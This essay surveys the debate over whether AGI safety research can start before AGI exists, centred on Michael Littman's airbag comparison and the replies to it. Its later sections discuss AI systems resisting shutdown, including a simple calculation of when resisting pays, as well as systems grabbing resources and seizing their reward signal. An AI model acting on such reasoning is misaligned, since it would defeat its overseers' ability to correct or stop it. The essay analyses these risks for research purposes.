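# Can AI safety be studied before there is an AGI to study? Michael Littman's airbag objection and the replies to it

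## What Littman's airbag objection says

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. One branch concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines as an AI system that matches or outdoes people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers began this work before anyone had built an AGI, and some of their colleagues in computer science doubted that it could achieve anything. One of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, said that proposing specific safeguards against AGI resembles "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

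Littman made the remark in an interview with Alexander Kruel. The wording here comes from a footnote in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments that dates the interview to 2015. In the four-sentence passage, Littman calls "seriously studying AGI safety in the absence of an understanding of AGI" futile, though he allows that "raising awareness and scoping out possibilities is fine". He then makes the airbag comparison and gives his reason: "Safety has to be addressed in context", and he calls the context here "absurdly speculative".

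Littman therefore distinguishes scoping from designing safety mechanisms. Scoping means raising awareness of a risk and mapping what might go wrong, without proposing how to prevent it. A safety mechanism is a specific technique or design feature meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as an off switch that the system cannot disable. Littman accepts scoping, and he rejects safety mechanisms only for AGI and for superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every domain.

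Littman has spent his career in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program acts, is rewarded or penalised for the results, and adjusts. He told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that he wrote his first such program, for noughts and crosses, before he knew the method had a name. According to Baek (2025), in *Man + Machine*, he earned a doctorate from Brown in 1996, became a professor there in 2012, and in 2022 began three years as head of the division that funds AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency. In July 2025 he became Brown's first associate provost for AI. He also chaired the 2021 edition of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a twice-a-decade assessment of the field, according to Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025).

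### The forecasts behind the objection

Littman answered written questions about AI risk in 2011, before he made the airbag comparison. His answers show what he was assuming when he later made it. He gave a 10% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112.

Littman was half joking about the earliest date, 2050. He added that it would also be the year someone proved P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think this is false. Littman had once plotted progress on 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. For a formula with *n* variables, the best algorithms take time proportional to *c* to the power *n*, and researchers had kept finding algorithms with a smaller *c*. If their results continued along a straight line, *c* would fall below 1 in 2050, and the running time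 would no longer grow exponentially. Littman said he had little confidence in forecasts from such graphs.

His answers about how quickly AI would advance around human level matter more for the objection. He put the chance that a human-level system could make itself massively superhuman in intelligence at essentially zero within days and 1% within five years. He reasoned that intelligence grows by experimenting with the world and seeing what works, and that introspection cannot replace this however fast the machine runs. He expected the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him taking the same view in the interview that contains the airbag remark, where he called the development of superhuman intelligence "an evolutionary process" and added that "Changes like that take time".

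The airbag comparison is reassuring only when combined with these forecasts. If nobody can design safeguards before understanding AGI, and an AGI could outgrow human control within days, then useful safety work would be impossible beforehand and too late afterwards. That would be a reason for alarm, or for not building AGI. Littman can recommend patience because he expects AGI to approach slowly, with time to add safeguards along the way, but someone could accept his comparison and reject that forecast.

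Another of Littman's answers from 2011 resembles the airbag objection but is a different claim. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly to humans before they attempt AGI, he said no. He thought it was impossible, since people "aren't even provably friendly to us" after thousands of years of practice in dealing with them. The airbag objection is about doing the work too soon, but if he is right about this, a proof will still be impossible once AGI exists. His answer also leaves room for safeguards that come without a proof, just as airbags are worth fitting even though they don't guarantee survival.

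Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier survey with the same title, lists the two claims separately, as "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" and "AI Can't be Safe". He answers the claim about timing by pointing to the many papers that safety researchers have published. This doesn't answer Littman's objection. Littman explained two years after the interview with Kruel that he doubted papers on AGI safety amounted to progress, and he never denied that people could write them.

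### The 2017 conversation

Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) gives the fullest account of Littman's reasons. The two talked in July 2017, when Kaufman was trying to assess the risk from superintelligence and wanted to know why a leading researcher thought long-term safety work had little value. Littman told him that people would probably build machines as smart as humans at some point, but that this was far off, both in years and in the conceptual work still to do.

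Kaufman asked Littman about prosaic AGI, a term he got from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It means AGI built by extending known techniques, chiefly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, without any new understanding of how intelligence works. Littman did not think this was possible. Working with deep learning had lowered his opinion of it, because when he tried to replicate published results, he often found that they depended on many settings being in just the right range. In a follow-up email, he objected to the whole style of reasoning. He wrote that physicists can extrapolate from what they know to the structure of distant galaxies, but that intelligence is not a physical quantity, and assuming that more computation will produce more of it is "a deeply unsubstantiated leap".

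Littman's concern about testing bears directly on safety mechanisms. He worried that researchers on AI risk were drawing conclusions that were consistent with one another but that nobody was checking against the world. Since no one could tell whether this was progress, he thought it probably was not. When Kaufman asked whether he meant the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for mathematical work on AI safety, Littman called its work an example of the approach, though he was not singling it out.

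The other concerned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper proposing practical research on the machine-learning systems of the day. Littman had only skimmed it. He called getting better at specifying what people want from a machine "a great research problem". He was working on it himself and was glad to see others pursue it because the results would be immediately useful. He did not think this work would help with AGI, because nobody knew what AGI would look like.

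Kaufman then asked what Littman would work on if prosaic AGI were possible. Littman found the supposition too far from his beliefs to imagine. He guessed that he would still not rank loss of control among the most urgent issues, but said he was unsure. His disbelief in prosaic AGI therefore supports his objection, but it is unclear from the conversation whether he would drop the objection if he came to believe that prosaic AGI was possible.

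### Littman's position since 2023

At the NSF, Littman helped to run a programme that funded AI safety research. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists his division among the sponsors, alongside Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has also funded much of the research on catastrophic risk from AI. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million. Littman told Federal News Network that the aim was software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to new data, which he called "an outstanding problem". He evidently does not object to safety research on learning systems that people already use.

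Littman has remained dismissive of the graver fears. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that in January 2015 he wrote that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humans is "purely science fiction". Polhemus (2015) also reports that in May of that year he called predictions of computers turning on people "simply not realistic". Ten years later his tone was lighter. Baek describes how Littman once asked an image generator for a globe made of paper clips, as a joke at the expense of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in whose thought experiment a machine told to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) summarises a podcast on which he said of people and programs, "we're in charge here".

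Since 2017, Littman's disbelief in prosaic AGI has softened only on mathematics. In August 2025 he told Brown University that AI was "still not showing deep insight", though its broad competence made it a powerful tool. In October 2026 he granted Scallan that training by consequences "has been quite effective" in mathematics, where a computer can give reliable feedback by checking each proof. He saw little change elsewhere. He thought that a robot navigating a house cannot gather experience fast enough, and that more data alone will not close the gap with what animals do: "There has to be something else."

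In the same interview, Littman said that neural networks have made the old problems of reinforcement learning "more solved in a practical sense" but no better understood. He therefore thinks engineers can succeed at a task without understanding how they did it, which helps in interpreting the airbag comparison.

### The argument in steps

Littman offered a comparison and one sentence of reasons. With a step supplied from the 2017 conversation, they make the following argument.

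1. A safety mechanism works by acting on particular features of a machine and of the circumstances in which people use it.
2. To design such a mechanism, and to tell whether it works, an engineer has to know those features fairly well.
3. Nobody yet understands AGI well enough to know them.
4. Present AI systems cannot stand in for AGI, because many conceptual breakthroughs lie between the two.
5. So nobody can usefully propose specific safety mechanisms for AGI today. **Mechanisms are ruled out.**
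6. Warning people and mapping what might go wrong take only a rough idea of the danger, which steps 1 to 4 leave intact. **Scoping is allowed.**

Step 4 comes from Littman's answer about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The argument needs this step because if present systems did resemble AGI in the features that matter, engineers could learn about those features by practising on present systems, and their ignorance of AGI would not prevent this. The most common published reply, that AI is already in use and safety work on it leads on to later systems, disputes this step.

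Step 2 doesn't specify how much an engineer needs to understand. "Fairly well" might mean a complete science of intelligence or a rough sketch of the design, and the less an engineer needs to know, the earlier the work can start. The word "futile" in step 5 is similarly vague. An early proposal with one chance in twenty of proving useful is a poor bet in most fields, but it still has some value, and Littman's comparison gives no way to distinguish a proposal that is unlikely to help from one that has no chance of helping.

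Step 6 is hard to reconcile with the 2017 email. If people cannot extrapolate from present knowledge to what a more intelligent machine would be like, they are also guessing when they map what might go wrong. Littman may tolerate scoping because a mistaken warning wastes less effort than a mistaken design, or because discussion teaches people something about the technology. In 2011 he said that the public was already oversensitive to AI risk but lacked the technical understanding to evaluate risks.

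Some research also falls between his two categories, and Littman does not assign it to either one in his four sentences. A proof that a certain kind of off switch cannot work, or a test that measures whether an AI system deceives its users, prevents no harm by itself but is much more specific than a warning.

### Three things that may be missing

"An understanding of AGI" could mean a theory of intelligence, experience with a built system, or knowledge of the setting in which people will use one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy combine these meanings. They describe the objection as a complaint that there is no superintelligent AI "on which to run experiments" or to provide context, and add in a footnote that Littman mainly emphasizes a deeper understanding of intelligence. The airbag example shows how the lack of each kind of understanding supports a different claim.

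A car's airbag is a folded bag with a sensor and a source of gas. When the sensor detects rapid deceleration, gas fills the bag within a few hundredths of a second, and the bag slows the driver's head before it can hit the steering wheel.

An airbag designer needs a theory of why crashes injure people. The car stops, the passenger keeps moving, and the steering wheel stops the passenger over too short a distance. This is ordinary mechanics, which physicists understood some two centuries before anyone drove a car. If theory is what the engineer needs, airbags are a poor example for Littman, because the theory existed long before the machine. With AI, the machine could come first. If engineers built AGI using methods that work without anyone knowing why, as Littman says they have done on smaller problems, the theory would still be missing once AGI was running. Safety research would then be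 as futile after AGI arrived as before, which few people on either side of the dispute would accept.

On one reading, Littman's objection is that safety researchers need a system to test. An airbag designer cannot work out from mechanics alone how hard a jolt should set off the sensor, or how far the driver's chest sits from the wheel. For that, the designer needs a car to test. Read this way, the objection stops applying once the first AGI is available for experiments. A natural reply is that a designer without a car can bolt a seat to a sled and stop the sled abruptly. This works only if the sled behaves enough like a car, just as testing weaker AI systems works only if they behave enough like AGI.

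**Setting.** A designer who has the theory and the car still has to know how people will use the car. A car needs an airbag on a motorway, but not if it only ever crosses a private estate at walking pace. An AGI that answers questions in a sealed laboratory likewise calls for different safeguards from one with a bank account and a staff. Designers can never know every use, because people go on finding new ones after the machine is on sale. But designers and governments can also choose the setting in advance. For example, people could propose and debate keeping an AGI off the internet with very little idea of how it works inside.

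Littman's own words fit the theory reading best. He spoke of understanding in 2015, of conceptual gaps in 2017, and in 2026 of methods that work without anyone understanding them better. His sentence about context fits the reading about setting. The demand for a machine to experiment on comes mainly from the survey's paraphrase, although his 2017 complaint about untested conclusions also supports it.

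Littman may be asking only for a rough account of AGI's design, not a finished science. People had the idea of AGI long before 2015, but they defined it by what the machine could do and left open how it would do it. A nineteenth-century inventor who had heard only of "a carriage that outruns any horse" would be in the same position, with no reason to expect a steering wheel or a driver seated behind it. A rough account of the design would have been enough for that inventor to start thinking about crashes. If the same is true of AGI, the objection depends mostly on whether today's methods already provide such an account, and so on whether prosaic AGI is possible.

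### LeCun, Ng and Zuckerberg

Three other well-known figures have made comparisons that people often cite together with Littman's. The closest to his comes from Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when "Turbo-jets were not invented yet", as TechSpot reported. His claim is about design knowledge, and on another occasion he said he wanted a "semi credible design". LeCun also pointed out that turbojets became "incredibly reliable and safe" in the end, and he expects AI to do the same. Littman's comparison doesn't imply this, since one can believe that airbags must wait for cars and also that the first cars will kill a great many people.

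Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has led AI groups at Google and Baidu, compared the fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point is about timing and probability, since people know how to prevent overcrowding on Mars, but the problem is remote and may never arise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a reply that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, objected that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. That answers Ng but almost none of Littman's objection, because working to build a machine does not by itself show anyone how to make it safe. Ng has elsewhere said that the "future is so uncertain" that such worries cannot be meaningfully considered, which is closer to Littman's objection.

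Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, was talking about regulation when he said that nobody rushed to make rules for aeroplanes "before we figured out how they'd fly in the first place", a line that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy take from a 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*. His claim is chiefly that the invention should come before the rules, though he also suggests, less strongly, that rule-makers need to know how the invention works. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy connect the claim with a fear of losing the technology's benefits. Littman's objection doesn't involve that fear. It concerns wasted research, and designing an airbag too early wastes little beyond the designer's time, whereas a premature rule can hold back an industry.

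## Arguments over designing safeguards before the machine exists

Littman justified his airbag comparison in one sentence, but others have argued the same case at length, some of them before him. Between 2010 and 2012, three people criticised the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers wanted a theory of safe AGI before anyone built one. All three critics thought the institute had started in the wrong place, though only one gave Littman's reason.

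### Goertzel, Wang and Karnofsky

Ben Goertzel was building an AGI system called OpenCog and had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity but doubted that theory alone was the best way to approach its ethics. He wanted researchers to build early-stage systems first, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, then study their behavior and form a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

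Goertzel was less dismissive of early theory than Littman. He had sketched a design called GOLEM, which he thought might lead to a provably safe AGI, and he set it aside only because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power. He proposed experimenting on an artificial toddler instead. Like Littman's willingness to wait, this proposal relies on a forecast, because the experiments are safe only if the toddler cannot suddenly make itself far more capable. Goertzel thought such a jump very unlikely until some system had plainly matched a highly intelligent human.

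Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, came closest to Littman's position. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, argued that safety research should come before research on AGI itself. Wang disagreed, saying that people have "no chance" of working out how to make an AGI safe until they understand how to build one.

Wang based this view on his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. He therefore expects an AGI's goals to change as it gains experience, so a designer can choose only its initial goals. In his view, making it safe is mostly a matter of educating it, which requires knowing how it learns. He expected people to discover most of this by working with "baby AGIs".

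Muehlhauser answered that most of the open problems on his list did not require a design. For example, nobody can tell an AGI to do what humans want without knowing what humans want, and philosophers and computer scientists can work on that now. Wang ended the exchange without addressing this example. The example is fair even on Wang's terms, because a teacher who cannot determine a pupil's character still has to know what to encourage. But knowing what humans want is only part of a safeguard, because somebody also has to be able to get a machine to act on it.

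The third critic, Holden Karnofsky, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donating to the institute. He thought there was a greater than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He also thought people would probably build powerful specialised AI before AGI and use it to think about AGI, which would make any earlier theory useless.

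Karnofsky had raised this idea a year earlier in a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. He compared building safety tools for AGI to designing Facebook before the Internet, or even before the computer, according to the transcript the two men edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one quite unlike what people imagined. He added that the steps they associated with defusing it might even be the ones most likely to set it off.

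Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where trying something is much better than doing nothing. His argument gives a reason to value work that reduces the risk, but it doesn't show that any particular work would. If Amodei's worry is sound, a poor attempt could be worse than no attempt.

Karnofsky's 2012 essay also contains a safety proposal of the kind Littman rejects, based on the general structure of software with no AGI to study. He recommended building AGI as a "tool" rather than an "agent". Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximize some measure. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool, like Google Maps, displays it and leaves the choice to the user.

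Tallinn had already pointed out in 2011 that this idea has a weakness, because anyone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for an action and carries that action out. Many AI agents now work roughly this way. A short program prompts a language model for the next action, executes it, and returns the result to the model. Tallinn identified the problem before seeing such a system, which is some evidence that people can reason usefully about a safeguard before they know the machine's design.

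### Specifications and settings

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety, used to work alongside engineers who designed parts that must not fail. Such engineers start from a specification, which states what the part has to do and under what conditions. A sensor, for instance, might have to deliver a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise below a stated limit, within a stated range of conditions. Engineers can test the sensor against each requirement, but only once the requirements have been specified.

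Byrnes thinks nobody can write a full specification for an AGI. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs companies, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos what to do in every future situation, because part of Amazon's success came from a cloud-computing business that no one had yet thought of. An AGI would also be valuable for acting on ideas that no one had thought of beforehand, so a complete list of correct actions would defeat its purpose.

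The lack of a full specification supports Littman's claim that safety depends on context, but people with a working AGI in the laboratory still could not list everything it should do. If an incomplete specification made safety research futile now, the research would still be futile after an AGI was built.

Byrnes concludes that researchers should try to specify the system's motives instead of its actions, though he admits he doesn't know how. Researchers can also write partial specifications. "The system halts within a second when an operator presses this button" makes sense as a requirement whatever the system is and whatever business it runs. Meeting it may be very hard if the machine can foresee the button and plan around it, but engineers can at least say what success would be.

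Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued that safety depends on the setting in which an AI model is used, not just on the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, so the harm depends on facts outside the model.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe how designers misjudge such facts. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently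 not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

In both cases the designers learned something about the setting after release that they could have learned before it. A predictive model should not use information that nobody will have when the prediction is made, and a reviewer can check for this on paper. A tester could have held a long conversation with Sydney before its release. Somebody only had to think of the possibility, and Littman allows this kind of thinking as scoping.

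Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about predicting the distant future. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They are willing to wait because they don't believe AI will suddenly leap ahead. Littman and Goertzel made similar forecasts. Anyone who does expect a leap has less reason to accept the advice to wait.

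### A change in how AI is built

In 2018, many AI safety researchers assumed that what they learned from the small learning programs of the day would help with AGI. Jon Gauthier, a machine-learning researcher, came back from a workshop on AI safety that year doubting this. He thought engineers might build AGI quite differently, and he illustrated the danger with the history of city transport.

New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses in the 1890s. Their dung polluted the air when dry, ran through the streets when wet, and attracted flies that helped to spread typhoid. Services carted some of it away to "manure blocks", and factories turned carcasses into glue. A planner of the time would reasonably have tried to improve these methods. Then motor vehicles replaced the horses, which made both the problem and its solutions irrelevant. Cars brought new dangers, such as exhaust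 fumes, which Gauthier says nobody in the age of horses could have foreseen.

Gauthier concluded that researchers may be working on problems that will vanish. He added that a problem may outlast its solutions. Runaway horses injured people in the street, as cars do, but the precautions against runaway horses looked nothing like airbags and stop lights. He listed nine assumptions behind the AI of 2018 and expected most to be obsolete within decades. One was that developers train a system before releasing it. Another was that a system learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. Both still hold for the leading systems of 2026, but eight years is too short to test a prediction about decades.

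Stop lights are a poor example for Gauthier because they predate cars. London put up the first one outside Parliament in 1868 to control horse-drawn traffic. The idea carried over to cars because drivers on two roads still needed to cross at the same place. Manure carts did not carry over, because only horses produce manure. A safeguard can therefore survive a change of technology if it acts on something the old and new technologies have in common.

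Gauthier's argument also reduces the value of early work without eliminating it. Suppose a safety method will help if today's techniques lead to AGI and will be worthless otherwise. If the techniques have a 30% chance of leading to AGI, the method is worth 30% of what it would be worth if they were certain to do so. That may be too little to justify the effort. Gauthier asked researchers to weigh their work this way and did not tell them to stop.

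Gauthier thanked Littman, among others, for discussion and comments on drafts. He wrote that several readers had suggested that safety research might still apply if the way AI is built changed. He agreed that this was true of the most philosophical research but was not convinced that it was true of technical work.

### "If and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement in *If and Then*, objected to a type of argument that begins by supposing a future technology and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, people are treating the supposition as a fact. For instance, someone may reasonably say that if scientists could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Without the "if", the argument implies that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder.

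One of Nordmann's examples was a 2006 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann complained that this turned a mere lack of certainty into a reason for concern. He contrasted it with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He thought that ethical concern was scarce, and that people who directed it at incredible futures would neglect technologies already changing their lives. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the warning against "speculative ethics" but agreed that the ethics of nanotechnology mattered.

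Nordmann did allow for reasonable extrapolation, and suggested that people could recognise it by checking whether a scenario underlies currently funded research. AI companies now name AGI as their goal and spend heavily on reaching it. AGI is therefore a proper subject of concern by Nordmann's test, whether or not it was in 2007.

Karnofsky made a related objection, that the Singularity Institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a similar argument, that a catastrophe depends on a chain of conditions and would not happen if any one of them failed. If five independent conditions each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. But the conditions may not be independent. For example, a company that rushes to build AGI may also be more likely to give it too much power.

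The way assumptions compound helps explain why Littman tolerates warnings but not mechanisms. A warning that AGI might resist being switched off is correct only if AGI pursues goals of some kind. A particular off switch also requires the AGI to represent those goals in a way the switch can act on. The mechanism depends on every assumption behind the warning, plus others about the AGI's design, so it is more likely to prove irrelevant.

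Rebecca Roache, a philosopher, replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists could discuss only likely developments, scientists would have to make progress without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She thought people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, and pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for an unlikely event if the harm would be severe enough.

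Roache's reply works against Nordmann but leaves Littman's objection largely unanswered. The expected benefit of preparing is roughly the probability of the event, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm the preparation would prevent. Roache shows that a large harm can make up for a small probability, but Littman's doubt is about the share that preparation would prevent. If safety mechanisms designed now would prevent none of the harm, their expected benefit is zero, however large the harm.

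*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* is a later defence of speculation, mainly about computing. It argues that speculative thinking can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people ask questions they might not otherwise raise. Littman could accept all of these benefits, which support scoping the problem more than designing safeguards.

### Problems that may hold across designs

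If some dangers arise in almost any AGI, people can study them without knowing which AGI somebody will build. The best-known candidate is convergent instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people pursue money, and such goals converge if agents with very different final aims would all have them. According to the argument, an AGI with almost any aim would do better with more resources and worse if somebody shut it down or changed its aims.

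In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) responded to Yann LeCun, who had compared a dangerous AGI to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. LeCun thought that only a series of stupid engineering mistakes could produce such a machine. Muehlhauser replied that the harm could be a side effect of an ordinary goal. He quoted Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them.

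Suppose a system controls a fixed stock of resources *R*. It uses an amount *x* on its task and leaves *R* − *x* for everyone else, and its score depends only on *x*. If the score keeps rising with *x*, the highest score comes at *x* = *R*, which leaves nothing for anyone else. This is true whether the score rises steeply or only slightly, and whatever method the system uses to find the maximum. But if the score stops rising at some smaller amount, using more than that doesn't increase it.

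The argument about shutdown is similar. Let *V*₁ be the system's estimate of how well its goal will turn out if it keeps running, and *V*₀ its estimate if someone turns it off. Suppose that resisting lowers the chance of shutdown by *p* but sets the goal back by *c*, in the same units. Resisting is worthwhile to the system when *p*(*V*₁ − *V*₀) is greater than *c*. *V*₁ is larger than *V*₀ for most goals that the system is itself working towards, and we can conclude this without knowing how the system works inside. The values of *p* and *c* depend on the setting, including who controls the switch.

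The formula also suggests that if a designer could make *V*₁ and *V*₀ equal, the system would be indifferent to being turned off and would have nothing to gain by resisting. Researchers have studied this idea mathematically in idealised agents. Making a real system indifferent is harder, because the designer has to know where and how the system stores what it values.

This reasoning concerns systems that choose actions for their consequences. Karnofsky noted that Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper, a standard source for the argument, includes having goals in its definition of AI. A tool that only displays answers might not meet this condition. For the argument to apply, a system must also plan far enough ahead for resources and shutdown to matter, and understand that people can turn it off.

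On Wang's account of intelligence, experience keeps changing an AGI's goals, so no fixed aim may last long enough for the system to protect it. Muehlhauser replied with Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its aims, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But an agent with a reason to prevent a change may still be unable to do so. People break promises to themselves that they have reasons to keep, and an early AGI's goals might drift in the same way.

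Wang also warned that a definition of AGI broad enough to include every design may leave little to say about any of them. He said that results about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, were hardly relevant to his own system, NARS, or to most AGI projects. His colleague Goertzel also had doubts about the argument's scope, and thought that it relied on separate AGIs competing for resources. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser denied that the argument needed any such competition. The calculations above support him, since each involves only one system.

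Convergent instrumental goals give researchers specific behaviors to look for before they know how an AGI will be designed. They can test whether a system acquires more resources than its task requires or behaves differently when it expects to be shut down. This reasoning applies only to systems with stable goals.

### The case for starting early

The writer Scott Alexander argued in his May 2015 essay *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* that people could already do useful research on giving AI the right goals, and that it would be unwise to wait until the need was obvious. His examples of what could go wrong included a system that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work that earns the reward, and a machine that carries out a request literally, in a way the person asking would hate.

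Both of Alexander's examples are specific enough to study. Any machine that takes instructions could follow them too literally, but only a machine that learns from rewards can seize its reward signal. Research on the second problem therefore assumes that future machines will learn from rewards, one of the assumptions Gauthier expected to disappear. Alexander shows that some work can start early, but he doesn't show that it will still apply to later machines.

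Byrnes has tried to do safety research for a method that doesn't yet exist. Like Gauthier, he thinks AGI will probably come from a new approach. He and Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, expect it to use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. George is trying to work out that algorithm. He has suggested that people will notice problems and adapt as AI develops gradually, but Byrnes wants researchers to learn how to shape an AGI's motives before one is built.

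This order is possible only if motives can be separated from learning, and Byrnes argues that they can. In his view the cortex does most of the learning, while older parts of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. He draws the same distinction in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games from rewards. If its programmers fixed the reward at zero, Byrnes says, it would act at random forever and never develop kindness. He concludes that a researcher could know everything about the learning algorithm and still not know how to make an AGI care about people.

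Byrnes also doubts that people will adapt in time. He points out that the Soviet Union ratified the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly continued a huge weapons programme, despite the obvious danger. This is a good reason not to assume that people will solve every problem once they see it, though Byrnes admits that he picked his examples to make the point.

Byrnes accepts Littman's point about context and responds by guessing the context. If his guess is right, his work could be ready when developers need it. He does not expect language models, the most capable AI systems today, to become AGI. If they do, much of his research will concern a machine that nobody built. A research community can reduce this risk by working from several guesses at once, but a single researcher usually cannot.

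In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about waiting to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

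The first half of the dilemma supports Littman. The members of the commission had real cars to examine and still misjudged the danger, so people with no AGI to examine are unlikely to do better. The second half suggests that following his advice could be dangerous, since manufacturers fitted airbags only after decades of deaths. Littman expects AGI to develop slowly enough for people to make similar corrections, but if he is wrong, they may not get the chance.

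Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly. For AGI, this might mean keeping a way to run hospitals or power grids without it. Governments could plan for that with very little understanding of the machine. But such a plan limits the damage from a failure without making the AGI itself safer, so it only partly answers an objection about safety mechanisms.

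### Counting the papers

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's shorter answer to Littman is that safety researchers have already published many papers. The number of papers shows only that people can do the work, though a large number could also make it more likely that some of the work is useful. If each of a hundred papers had an independent 1% chance of proving useful, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one was. But papers in a field usually share assumptions. Suppose all hundred are useless unless AGI has fixed goals, and there is a 10% chance that it will. The chance that any of them is useful is then at most 10%, even if researchers write another thousand that share the assumption. Karnofsky's doubt was about a shared assumption of this kind. To reduce the risk that all the papers are useless, researchers need some that rely on different assumptions.

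Better evidence would come after publication, if engineers used a method on a later system or an experiment confirmed a prediction that critics had thought unlikely. Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute for something similar in 2011, suggesting that people with real insight into AGI should be able to produce a better speech-recognition or translation program along the way. Tallinn compared this to requiring that a cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else. That is a fair reply to a demand for products, but the institute still needed a way to tell whether it was making progress, which was also Littman's worry in 2017.

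Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also compare waiting for AGI to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. The comparison shows why delay is dangerous, but people who make extinguishers have studied fire and put out many fires. Littman says safety researchers lack this kind of knowledge. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's observation that AI is already in use is a stronger reply, because it suggests where researchers could get that knowledge.

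### Which gap each argument concerns

Littman's phrase "an understanding of AGI" could refer to a theory of intelligence, a system to test, or knowledge of the setting. Wang and Gauthier are mainly concerned with theory, by which they mean only a rough account of the design. Karnofsky is also concerned with theory when he predicts that better tools will make today's concepts useless. Convergent instrumental goals, Alexander's examples and Byrnes's separation of motives from learning are all replies to this concern. They succeed to the extent that the eventual AGI has the features they assume.

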